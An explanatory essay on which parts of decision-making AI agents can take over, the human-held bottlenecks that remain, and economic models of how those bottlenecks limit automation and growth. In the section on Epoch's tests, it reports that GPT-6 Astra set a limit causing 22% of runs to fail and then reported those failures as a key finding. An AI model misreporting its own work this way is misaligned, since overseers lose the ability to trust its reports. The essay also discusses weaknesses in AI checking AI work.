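# Human-held bottlenecks and how fast autonomous AI can replace human decision-making

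## Which decisions can AI take over, and what do humans still hold?

Autonomous AI means an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Companies already use such systems, called agents, to write software, run experiments and do office work. But even a good decision may need legal authority or physical work before it takes effect. An agent might choose equipment as well as any purchasing manager, but the order may still need a legally binding signature, and someone may still have to unload the delivery.

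An input of this kind is a human-held bottleneck. Only people currently supply it, and without it an AI's decision cannot take effect or cannot be safely relied on. Researchers disagree about how long such bottlenecks will last. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, expect competition to drive the leading AI companies to remove theirs until no person remains in the process. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) treats human judgment as a structural requirement of any AI that serves people. Much of the disagreement depends on which part of a decision one has in mind.

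### The five parts of a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides decision-making into four steps: generating proposals (initiation), choosing which go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and measuring and rewarding the deciders' performance (monitoring). It treats bearing the risk as a separate function. Fama and Jensen wanted to explain large companies, where managers decide and shareholders take the loss. They hypothesised that such organisations survive by keeping ratification and monitoring separate from initiation and implementation. An AI agent is an extreme case of their manager because it owns nothing and loses nothing when a purchase goes wrong. By their reasoning, somebody else ought to ratify what it proposes.

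For AI, it helps to divide the decision process slightly differently, into proposing, judging, authorising, carrying out and answering for the result. Ratification combines weighing the options with having the power to approve one, and these can now be separated. A hospital buying a scanner is one example.

The purchase begins when someone notices that patients wait seven weeks for a scan and suggests a second machine. An agent with access to the booking system could notice this and write the case for buying. It could also search much more widely than a busy department head would. When Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. But Mollick had set the goal, and somebody at the hospital has to care about waiting times. In a survey of research tasks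 done with AI, *Atria Dawn* (2026) likewise found that people set the goal, while agents generated most of the options and nearly all of the code and text.

Judging means comparing the bids, the service contracts and the likely demand. Agents can do the reading and arithmetic today. They are less reliable on facts the tender documents leave out, such as the radiographers' strong dislike of one manufacturer's software.

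The finance director or the board gives final approval for a hospital's purchases, but nothing technical prevents the hospital from giving an agent its purchasing credentials. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, describes authority as a continuum that an organisation can delegate in stages. For example, a hospital might let an agent reorder gloves up to a monthly limit and leave scanner purchases to the board.

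Half the work of carrying out the purchase is paperwork, which an agent can handle. For the other half, people take down a wall, lift in a machine weighing several tonnes, connect it and test it.

Last, somebody answers for the result. If the scanner stands idle or injures a patient, the hospital and specific people in it face the regulator, the newspapers and perhaps a court. An agent can explain why it ranked the bids in a given order, but it cannot pay damages or lose its job. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) warns that the people formally accountable for a decision can end up without knowledge of it or effective control over it. A director who signs an agent's 200-page comparison after reading only the summary is in roughly that position.

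AI companies have gone furthest in splitting decisions this way. Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, report that AI writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that AI systems do most of the first-pass review of other AI systems' work. Decision-making is less automated than coding or review. People still set the higher-level research directions, and senior staff still make the go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model.

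### What people still supply

Four human-held inputs recur across these parts.

- Verification is finding out whether an AI's output or action is right, safe and what people wanted.
- Legal standing is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and face lawsuits, and hold offices or licences.
- Trust is the willingness of others (patients, suppliers, insurers, a board) to rely on the decision.
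- Physical actuation is carrying out a decision in the material world, by human hands or by machines.

Buying and installing the scanner requires all four. Somebody must confirm that the agent's comparison is sound, the contract needs a legally recognised party, the board and the bank must agree, and the crew must arrive with the crane.

None of these is held entirely by humans. Verification is the clearest case, because machines already check a good deal of other machines' work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines which checks in software security require a person. A checker from the same model family as the builder tends to miss the errors the builder makes, so it adds less safety than it seems to. Models of a different origin, conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore the missing independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. Ghanem leaves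 three things to people: authority over the specification (what the system is supposed to do), accountability, and the power to halt everything as a last resort.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It holds that designers can delegate execution, verification and routine decisions, while people or institutions keep the authority to set and revise purposes. The claim is about "human-serving" systems, and for them it is nearly true by definition, because a system whose purposes nobody can revise no longer serves anybody. It is a sensible rule for designers but not a forecast that companies will follow it, and Pistillo and colleagues doubt that they will.

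### Three reasons a person is still there

A person may remain in a decision because AI cannot do that part of the work, because a rule forbids AI from doing it, or because people would rather deal with a person. All three look identical from outside, since each puts a human name on a form, but the human's role ends differently in each case.

When humans keep a task only because AI can't do it, that bottleneck ends once engineers build a better system, which can happen quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to hand its own regular tasks to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that one task, making basic charts, was dropped from the test because the model Claude Fable 5.1 usually got such a chart right at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now leave part of their everyday chart-making to AI, a change that didn't require anyone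 to amend a law or win an argument.

A rule against letting AI make a decision can remain after AI becomes able to make it well. Even if a model outperformed every finance director, a hospital's rules would still require the director's signature until the board changed them. A board short of money could also drop the requirement even though the AI had not improved. A rule requiring a human decision can also stay in force after the human stops exercising judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the European case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The lender formally made the decision, but it adopted SCHUFA's score without further consideration, so the score legally counted as the decision.

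The preference for human decision-makers weakens one person at a time, as AI builds a track record and the gap between human and AI prices grows, but one bad accident can restore it. Fable 5.2 asked Mollick whether it could start sending public-records requests to local governments. No statute required him to refuse, but he told it to make a demonstration instead because he worried that the business would take customers' money and serve them poorly. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, adds that a human promising profits for twenty minutes of attention a month would also face some questions.

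A useful test is to ask whether the person would still be there if the AI did the task perfectly. The crane crew would not be, given good enough robots. The board would still vote, at least for a while, because the rule requiring its vote would remain, and perhaps so would the public's wish to have someone to blame. Many human roles exist for more than one of these reasons, so removing a single reason changes little.

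### How much a missing input matters

How much a bottleneck slows work depends on whether something else can replace it. Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when it makes the other less valuable. Suppose AI agents write fifty purchasing cases a week where hospital staff used to write two. The staff's skill at writing cases loses value because the agents substitute for it, while the time of the one director who can approve the cases becomes much more valuable because more cases are waiting for approval.

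The elasticity of substitution measures how far the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes. If agent work becomes 10% cheaper relative to staff work, and the hospital responds by raising its ratio of agent work to staff work by 20%, the elasticity is about 2. If the ratio rises by only 5%, the elasticity is about 0.5, and an elasticity below one means that every input is essential.

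A small calculation shows how much hangs on it. Economists often write output Y from AI work A and human work H, with equal weights and elasticity σ, as

Y = (½A^r + ½H^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

If one unit each of AI and human work produces an output of 1, the effect of multiplying AI work by a hundred while human work stays fixed depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to about 30, and it would still be 25 without any human work. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 1.98 and stays below 2 however much AI work is added, but it falls to zero without human work. If each input earns what it adds at the margin, the human share of income goes from a half to about 9% with an elasticity of 2, and to about 99% with an elasticity of 0.5.

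The elasticity depends on the technology and rules in place at the time, so a better robot or a new law can raise it.

Three further ideas build on this one. In O-ring production, the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step ruins the whole. Cost disease is the rise in the relative cost of work whose productivity grows slowly while other work gets cheaper. A complementary asset is something a new technology needs to earn money or have an effect, and someone else may own it.

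### What agents can do in late 2026

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents reliably completed some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That is already out of date. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a model that can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. The company announced the model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

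*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the best single measure of the change in paid work. It collected 240 real projects, mostly from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and input files. Human evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and counted the project as automated if a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's version as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Fable 5.2 now scores 41.3%, against 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

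That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months on whole projects. Of the steps in the hospital's purchase, however, it measures little besides carrying out the work. The client had already decided what to commission and written it down, and a person judged the result. No agent committed anyone's money, and nobody had to answer for a failure.

Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that needs physical labour, contact with the client or a team, and work whose quality can only be judged over time. Buying a scanner would be excluded on all four grounds. Some features of the test lower the score. The researchers excluded content writing partly because AI could already do so much of it, and they told the agents not to ask questions, a restriction that sensible freelancers would not accept.

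Evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average to check each comparison because the early agents' errors were often obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expected checking to take longer as the agents' work improved.

There is less evidence on judging, and it is less favourable to AI. In Epoch's October test, the leading models met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its own staff, but staff would have rejected or revised every output. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard. Epoch is one small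 organisation with exacting standards, so the exact percentage matters less than the kind of mistake. Mollick saw a similar mistake when Fable 5.2 built a literature course that was accurate but joyless. The model fixed the course in minutes once Mollick complained, but it had not identified the problem on its own.

*Atria Dawn* reports that, of 588 research tasks that ran into a difficulty, 447 (about three in four) resumed with human help. That help ranged from a clarification to taking over the task entirely. The paper concludes that judgment, rather than execution, is the scarce input, and that each human judgment governs more agent actions than before.

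### Slowing AI and steering it

That kind of scarcity gives people a place in the process, but it may not give them any say over the outcome. People arguing about human bottlenecks often assume that the first implies the second.

How much an input slows AI down is a separate question from whether it lets people steer what AI does. The crane crew can delay the scanner by six weeks but has no influence over which scanner arrives. The board's signature takes a minute and delays almost nothing, but it can change the purchase if the board is free to refuse, knows enough to tell a bad proposal from a good one, and gets a different scanner, or none, when it refuses. A bottleneck that meets those conditions is an oversight lever. A signature that satisfies the rule without affecting the decision is nominal approval, though it looks the same on the form.

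## How can one human step hold back an automated process?

In the hospital's scanner purchase, the crane crew can delay delivery by six weeks, and a careless director can ruin the purchase in a minute by approving the wrong machine. Faster AI shortens a slow process, but it doesn't fix a result that one bad step has already spoiled.

### Quality multiplies

The economist Michael Kremer gave the standard account of the quality problem in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart because a single rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. In the simplest version of the model, output is the product of the qualities of the steps:

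Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A quality of 1 means that the step goes perfectly, and 0 means that it destroys the value of everything else. The qualities multiply, so ten steps at 0.99 each give an output of about 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.5, output drops to about 0.46. If the qualities were averaged instead, the same lapse would lower the score only from 0.99 to 0.94. The other nine steps can't make up for the bad one, because even if all nine became perfect, output would rise only to 0.50.

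The same multiplication makes improving the weak step more valuable as the other steps get better. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.04 to output when the other nine steps run at 0.9, and 0.09 when they run at 0.99. The economist David Autor applied this to automation in 2015, writing that when machines make some steps cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the passage. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) multiplies the output of whole workers in the same way, so each worker's output counts for more when colleagues do well.

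Kremer's formula assumes that nobody corrects a fault before the process ends. Often somebody catches it and redoes the step, so the firm loses time instead of quality. A hospital that orders a scanner with the wrong voltage loses an afternoon if it notices before the scanner ships, but much more if it notices when the crane is already outside to lift the scanner in.

### Time adds up

Suppose ten steps take an hour each, one after another. AI makes nine of them instant and a person still does the tenth. The process now takes one hour instead of ten, so it is ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI can make it eleven. If AI does the nine steps s times as fast as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

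10 / (1 + 9/s)

which is 5.3 when s is 10, 9.2 when s is 100 and 9.9 when s is 1,000. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The ceiling on the speedup depends on how long the human step takes, so counting steps can mislead. If the tenth step were a one-minute signature, the ceiling would be about 540-fold instead of tenfold.

Adding reviewers increases the number of cases an organization can handle but doesn't shorten each review. If a review takes an hour, ten reviewers can clear ten cases an hour instead of one, but each case still takes an hour. Hiring more staff can therefore clear a hospital's queue of thousands of small orders, but it doesn't help a grid operator who has ten seconds to decide whether to cut the power.

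Economists apply the same limit to whole economies, where the scarcest essential task sets the pace. Within a single job, automating nine of ten tasks also gives the worker more time for the tenth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that remainder becomes a better job and when it is just less work for fewer people.

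### Where the freed time goes

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to Kremer's model. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks. A task that gets x of those hours reaches quality a × x, where a is the worker's productivity. The firm can instead rent a machine that performs a task at a fixed quality θ for a price r. Because the qualities multiply, the worker does best by dividing the hours evenly, and output without machines is

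Y = (ah/n)^n

If machines take k of the tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the n − k that remain:

Y = θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that output can therefore rise even when the machine does its tasks somewhat worse than the worker did, because the worker now does the other tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

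In a simple example, a worker has four tasks and four hours, and each hour spent on a task adds 1 to its quality, with no upper limit. Without machines, every task has quality 1 and output is 1. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality 1.2, and renting it costs 2 per task, in the same units as output. The table leaves out the wage, which is the same in every row except the last, where the firm pays none.

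| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output | Output minus machine rent | Value of a further hour of work, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1⅓ | 2.84 | 0.84 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.76 | 1.76 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.91 | 0.91 | 1.73 |
| 4 | none | 2.07 | −5.93 | none |

Automating one task nearly triples output, but the rent exceeds the gain and leaves the firm worse off, while automating two tasks is profitable. A manager who tried automating one task at a time would reject the first and never discover that automating two was worthwhile. Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect firms to adopt automation in bundles, even when the machines improve smoothly. At these prices, the firm automates nothing until machine quality reaches about 1.12, then automates two tasks at once.

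The last column shows why pay can rise. With two tasks automated, a further hour of the worker's time is worth 2.88 instead of 1, because good machine work now multiplies whatever the worker adds. Whether the worker receives any of that gain depends on bargaining and on how much more customers buy when the price falls. In Imas's example, ten workers each become ten times as productive at making calculators, but customers want no more calculators than before, so the firm dismisses nine of the workers.

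In the same case, the worker becomes more valuable to the firm as machines improve, then loses nearly all of that value as they catch up with the worker's quality. If machines have taken three tasks, the worker can put all four hours into the fourth and reach a quality of 4. The most the firm would then pay to keep the worker instead of renting a fourth machine is 18 when machine quality is 2, 29 when it is 3, and 2 when it is 4.

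Employers also have more reason to automate a job's remaining tasks as fewer of them are left. Imas compares spending $10 million to automate one task while nineteen others still need a worker with spending the same sum on the only task left. The second investment saves an entire wage. A reader commenting on Imas's essay predicted that firms would wait until other companies had automated nearly everything, then eliminate the job overnight. Gans writes only that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible.

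Much depends on whether extra attention improves the work. In Gans's examples, it does. A radiologist freed from routine triage can spend longer on difficult diagnoses, and a lawyer freed from document review can think about strategy. A finance director with four hours for the scanner bids will probably choose better than one with twenty minutes, but spending four hours on a signature doesn't improve it. Even where extra time helps, the gains stop at some point. If they stopped at a quality of 1.5, the machine would match the human at 1.5 instead of 4, and the worker's value would rise for a much shorter time.

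### Why a person in the middle is expensive

Gans and Goldfarb's tasks have no order. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) puts tasks in sequence and gets a result much less favorable to the person who remains.

In the model, a firm must complete a series of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the output. AI can also do several consecutive steps, called a chain, passing its work from one to the next. A chain needs only one human check, on the output of its last step.

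If AI gets a step right with probability q and one check takes time t, the person expects to spend t/q on it, because bad work goes back for another attempt. For a chain of m steps the expected time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)

where t is the time needed to check the last step only. This is Kremer's product again, except that an unreliable step now causes retries instead of a ruined result. Adding a step to the chain adds no checking time per attempt and only lowers the odds of success. Giving that step to a person cuts the chain, and any AI work before the cut needs a check of its own.

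Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check of AI's work | AI's chance of success | Expected time if AI does it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do steps 1 and 2 and the AI should do step 3, for a total expected time of 35.4. The person has a clear advantage on step 2 because the AI fails it seven times in ten. But if the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the final result, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. That is less than half as long, even though the chain fails about three times in four and the person has to check it nearly four times on average.

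The person at step 2 spends 6 units of time, but keeping them there takes 19.8 units of the firm's time. Most of the difference comes from step 1, which the AI nearly always gets right but which takes as long to check as to do. While a person does step 2, somebody has to do or check step 1, but this is no longer necessary once the AI does both steps. A firm that wants to cut costs will therefore remove the person from step 2, even though they are better at it than the AI. If the process had only steps 2 and 3, the person would have stayed, because chaining those steps takes 14.8 units, compared with 10.4 when the person does step 2.

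Where a step falls in the process therefore matters as much as how well AI does it. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the lowest-cost plan is to do all four by hand, at a cost of 28. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do both as a chain, and the cost falls to 24.2. The paper's February version compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer's research, slides and examples all come before the class, so AI can prepare them in one go. A tutor does the same kinds of work in between listening to the student, so AI has few consecutive steps to chain together.

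Both papers criticise the popular "exposure" scores, which count how many of a job's tasks AI could help with. Gans and Goldfarb argue that the scores overstate how many people AI will displace, because the remaining tasks gain value. Under the chaining model, the scores can instead understate displacement, because AI can also take over steps that it does badly. Chaining is a greater threat to a person whose work sits between two blocks of AI work than to one who sets the goal at the start or approves the result at the end.

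The change can also come late and all at once. In a two-step example, Demirer and colleagues rate the general quality of AI from 0 to 1. AI takes over the easy step at 0.5, but the person keeps the hard step until about 0.92, when the firm chains the two steps together. Someone who watched AI improve from 0.5 to 0.9 might reasonably have concluded that the human step was permanent.

The weakest part of the model is the check at the end. Demirer and colleagues assume that it takes no longer for a long chain than for a single step. In the three-step example, though, the final check could take 9 units instead of 4 before putting the person back in the middle would save time. Their assumption that the check catches every failure matters more. If the checker let through one bad output in ten, about 1% of accepted outputs would be faulty when a person did steps 1 and 2 correctly, compared with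 about 22% for the full chain, because many more bad outputs would reach the checker. A firm that tracked only hours would see the time saved but miss the increase in errors.

The checker may also know less than the person who used to do the work. Only the last step's output needs checking, so the firm only needs to hire someone who can check that. If agents gather the hospital's requirements, collect the bids and score them in one run, the director can still refuse their recommendation but no longer sees the earlier stages, where a bad assumption would have been easier to spot.

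To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined a US government database of occupational tasks with Anthropic's 2025 data on what people use Claude for. Tasks done with AI were next to each other more often than chance would predict, in runs averaging 1.45 tasks. Among similar tasks in different occupations, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if it was directly next to another task done with AI. In a separate catalogue of business processes, firms used AI less where the steps suited to it were scattered, though the occupational data showed no clear effect of this kind.

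This evidence is modest support for chaining, because a language model supplied the order of the tasks within each occupation and the results are correlations. They don't show that any firm removed a person who was better than the AI. The usage data also predate agents that work for days at a time, so the short runs are weak evidence of how long chains are now.

### When a firm can redesign the step away

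Both models assume a fixed list of steps, and Demirer and colleagues state that they leave out steps appearing or disappearing. Real firms change the list. Imas describes "dark warehouses" abroad, which run around the clock with very few people. Their designers planned them for machines from the start, so nobody had to build a robot that could do each job in an ordinary warehouse. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues suggest that if AI can't usefully take over pieces of a tutor's work, it may eventually replace the whole session.

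A redesign can also leave a person in authority but have them decide much less often. The hospital's monthly limit on glove orders works this way. Approving 3,000 orders a year at five minutes each would take 250 hours, while setting the limit takes perhaps one. Sampling has a similar effect. In the ten-step process above, reviewing one case in twenty raises the average speed-up from ten times to two hundred, but the other nineteen go through without review.

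Redesign is hardest where a step interacts with many others. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied the American telephone company AT&T, where operators once connected calls by hand. They argue that a single task can hold up automation if it interacts with enough other tasks. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change*, argue that AI's decisions vary more from case to case, which causes problems where other decisions depend on them. For example, an agent that chose the best scanner for each of four purchases might choose four different manufacturers, and the hospital would then need four kinds of spare parts and four training courses. An organisation made up of fairly independent modules can change one without disturbing the rest.

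Volume matters too, because a firm pays for a redesign once and recovers a little of the cost with each case. At AT&T, automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the technology improved and service areas grew. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) counts management know-how, restructuring and process redesign among the costs of adopting AI, besides the model itself. A hospital can recover such costs on gloves, which it orders every week. It may buy a scanner only once in ten years, so the old process with its human steps will probably do for that. Redesign is becoming easier to justify, however, because much of the work is software and paperwork, which agents increasingly do. A new company also avoids the cost of dismantling an old process.

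Even where a human step survives, a different person may end up doing it. Gans, in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, points out that once automation breaks up a job, the firm decides whether to combine the remaining tasks into one broad role or several specialist ones. A skill that used to earn the whole salary may no longer be part of the job. A hospital might still need someone to question the agent's choice of scanner, but give that task to a specialist in checking AI systems who has never bought medical equipment.

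The assumption that steps are fixed holds best when the firm does not control them. A company can abolish its own internal sign-off, but not an inspection that a regulator requires or a meeting that its largest customer insists on. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* adds that allocating authority and settling conflicts are hard to remove even inside the firm. If radiology and surgery both want the same money, an agent can rank the two requests, but somebody with authority over both departments still has to turn one down. The process needs that person for as long as the losing department will accept the answer from a person and not from an agent.

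## How much could the remaining human work slow the whole economy?

A firm can often redesign its work to avoid a slow human step, but across an economy of millions of firms, some essential steps will always be harder to redesign than others. How much those steps slow the whole economy depends on how well cheap AI work can make up for scarce human work. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1960s, starting with the work of musicians.

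### The string quartet

Four musicians need about 40 minutes to play Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, as they did in 1826, but their pay has risen enormously. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains that a quartet has to pay its cellist enough to stop the cellist from leaving for a better-paid job. So when factories become more productive and raise wages, concerts cost more too. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in a passage reprinted by Quotables (2019), calculated that a performance of the piece cost 23 times as much in 2010 as in 1826, relative to other goods, a rise of about 1.7% a year.

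William Baumol and William Bowen made the quartet famous, and Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) turned the idea into a model of the whole economy, with two sectors that pay the same wage. Output per hour stays constant in the first sector and grows at a rate r in the second. The cost of the first sector's product relative to the second's therefore grows at rate r without limit. If r is 2% a year, this relative cost doubles about every 35 years.

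The outcome depends on whether people can do without the expensive product. Baumol gives the example of large stately houses, which people gave up because they became too costly to run even for the wealthy. If people keep consuming both products in the same proportions as before, a growing share of workers has to move into the slow sector. Growth in total output is then r multiplied by the share of workers still in the fast sector. If each sector starts with half the workers and r is 2%, the economy grows by 1% a year at first and by only 0.24% a year a century later.

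Helland and Tabarrok object to the word "disease" because this is still growth. Concerts became expensive because society got better at making other things, and society can now afford more concerts as well as more of those other things.

Baumol also saw that a substitute can sometimes replace what a slow sector produces. Live performance has hardly changed, but broadcasting and recording gave millions of people something close to it at very little cost. Whether substitutes can replace work that AI can't yet do depends partly on what customers want. Sometimes, as at a concert, human labour is part of what they pay for, but in other cases they want only the result and would happily accept a substitute.

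### What is essential and hard to improve

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies Baumol's idea to AI. In its model, the economy needs many tasks, which machines gradually take over from people. Because every task is essential, growth depends less on what the economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

Aghion and colleagues calculate that machines have become about a hundred billion times faster at arithmetic since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations have improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much more they can improve. Because the economy needs electricity as well as arithmetic, it can't grow as fast as computers improve.

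In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, but labour still earns about two-thirds of all income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them, while the few remaining human tasks become very expensive. Growth stays steady throughout, so someone who looked only at growth and wages would think automation had barely started.

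### What perfect automation of half the economy would add

The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Divide the economy's tasks into two groups. AI will take over the first, which has output X, while the second, with output Z, stays as it is. The earlier formula for AI and human work applies again, except that the weights can now differ:

Y = (αX^r + (1 − α)Z^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

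and α is the weight of the first group. If σ is below one, r is negative.

In a competitive market, each group's share of total costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. If the first group's cost share is s, the second group's term, (1 − α)Z^r, equals (1 − s)Y^r.

Now suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at the first group of tasks, so that X grows without limit. Because r is negative, X^r shrinks to zero, and only the second term remains. The new level of output, Y′, is given by

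Y′^r = (1 − s)Y^r

and therefore

Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(1/r) = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Cost share of the tasks AI takes over | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 5.1 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 10,000 |

When σ reaches one, the gain becomes infinite in every row, because the economy no longer strictly needs the other tasks. Two people who agree that AI will do half of all work perfectly can therefore still disagree about whether the economy will grow by a fifth or become sixteen times larger.

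The 2% row roughly corresponds to software. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that such weak links will delay the large gains from AI. Slides from a talk he gave in May put the gain from infinite software at 2% of GDP, assuming a σ of about 0.5. At 0.3, the gain is less than 1%.

Conversable Economist (2026) reports that in the published version of Jones's essay, GDP rises by 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.3, GDP would rise by 35%.

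The calculation behind these gains holds the other inputs fixed, so the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do no other work. Suppose instead that everyone could do every job equally well, and that all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. With half the work automated, twice as many people would be doing the other half. Output would then rise by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.2 at a σ of 0.2, and by 4 instead of 2 at a σ of 0.5. Retraining accountants as nurses or electricians takes time, so the true figure should lie between the figures for these two cases and rise as people retrain.

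Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set σ at 0.3. They cite estimates of how easily machines and labour replace each other in the economy as a whole. One survey of those estimates finds an average of 0.3, and more recent papers find values from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ because they include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines, while σ describes a fixed division of tasks. They also observe that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% during the dot-com boom to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

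This is reasonable evidence that σ has been below one, but much weaker evidence that it is 0.3. The choice of value within the range of published estimates matters a great deal, because perfect automation of half the economy adds 35% to output if σ is 0.3 and about 400% if it is 0.7.

### What earlier automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much past growth depended on machines taking over new tasks. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than a person. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain builds up later, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would.

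Jones and Tonetti used official US accounts for private business from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture over almost the same period, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. Those accounts record output, labour and capital, but not which tasks machines did, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector. Each had to be a task that people could do and that the sector already needed in 1950. They then asked the tool to estimate how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By the tool's estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

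Jones and Tonetti also had to assume that the tasks firms automated used, on average, at least as much labour as those left to people. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy to automate, while walking and handling objects are easy for people but often hard to automate.

These inputs imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of productivity growth (output growth beyond what extra labour and capital explain) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, because the two-thirds of work still done by people would have limited total output even as machines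 became extremely good at the other third.

If that is right, further improvement at work AI already does well will add little, and most of the gain will come from AI taking on work that people still do. But the figure depends heavily on σ. The loss falls to 57% with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134% with σ at 0.5, which would mean that productivity had declined.

Jones and Tonetti's reliance on ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation is a bigger problem. When they halve its estimate, the machines' guaranteed lead over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They give no figure for the lost growth, which an earlier version of the paper put at essentially all productivity growth. Automation may still have mattered as much as they think, but their method could no longer show it. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times.

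### Two simulations of the future

The second half of the paper models a future in which machines take over tasks in research as well as in ordinary production. Automation then produces more ideas, those ideas improve the machines, and the better machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run this loop at two speeds.

The slower simulation continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are only 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

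Growth in the model keeps accelerating towards infinite output, which no real economy can produce, so something the model omits would have to stop the acceleration. Jones and Tonetti emphasise that even if every industry behaved like the computer industry, the explosion would take about 40 years from the simulation's start in 2020.

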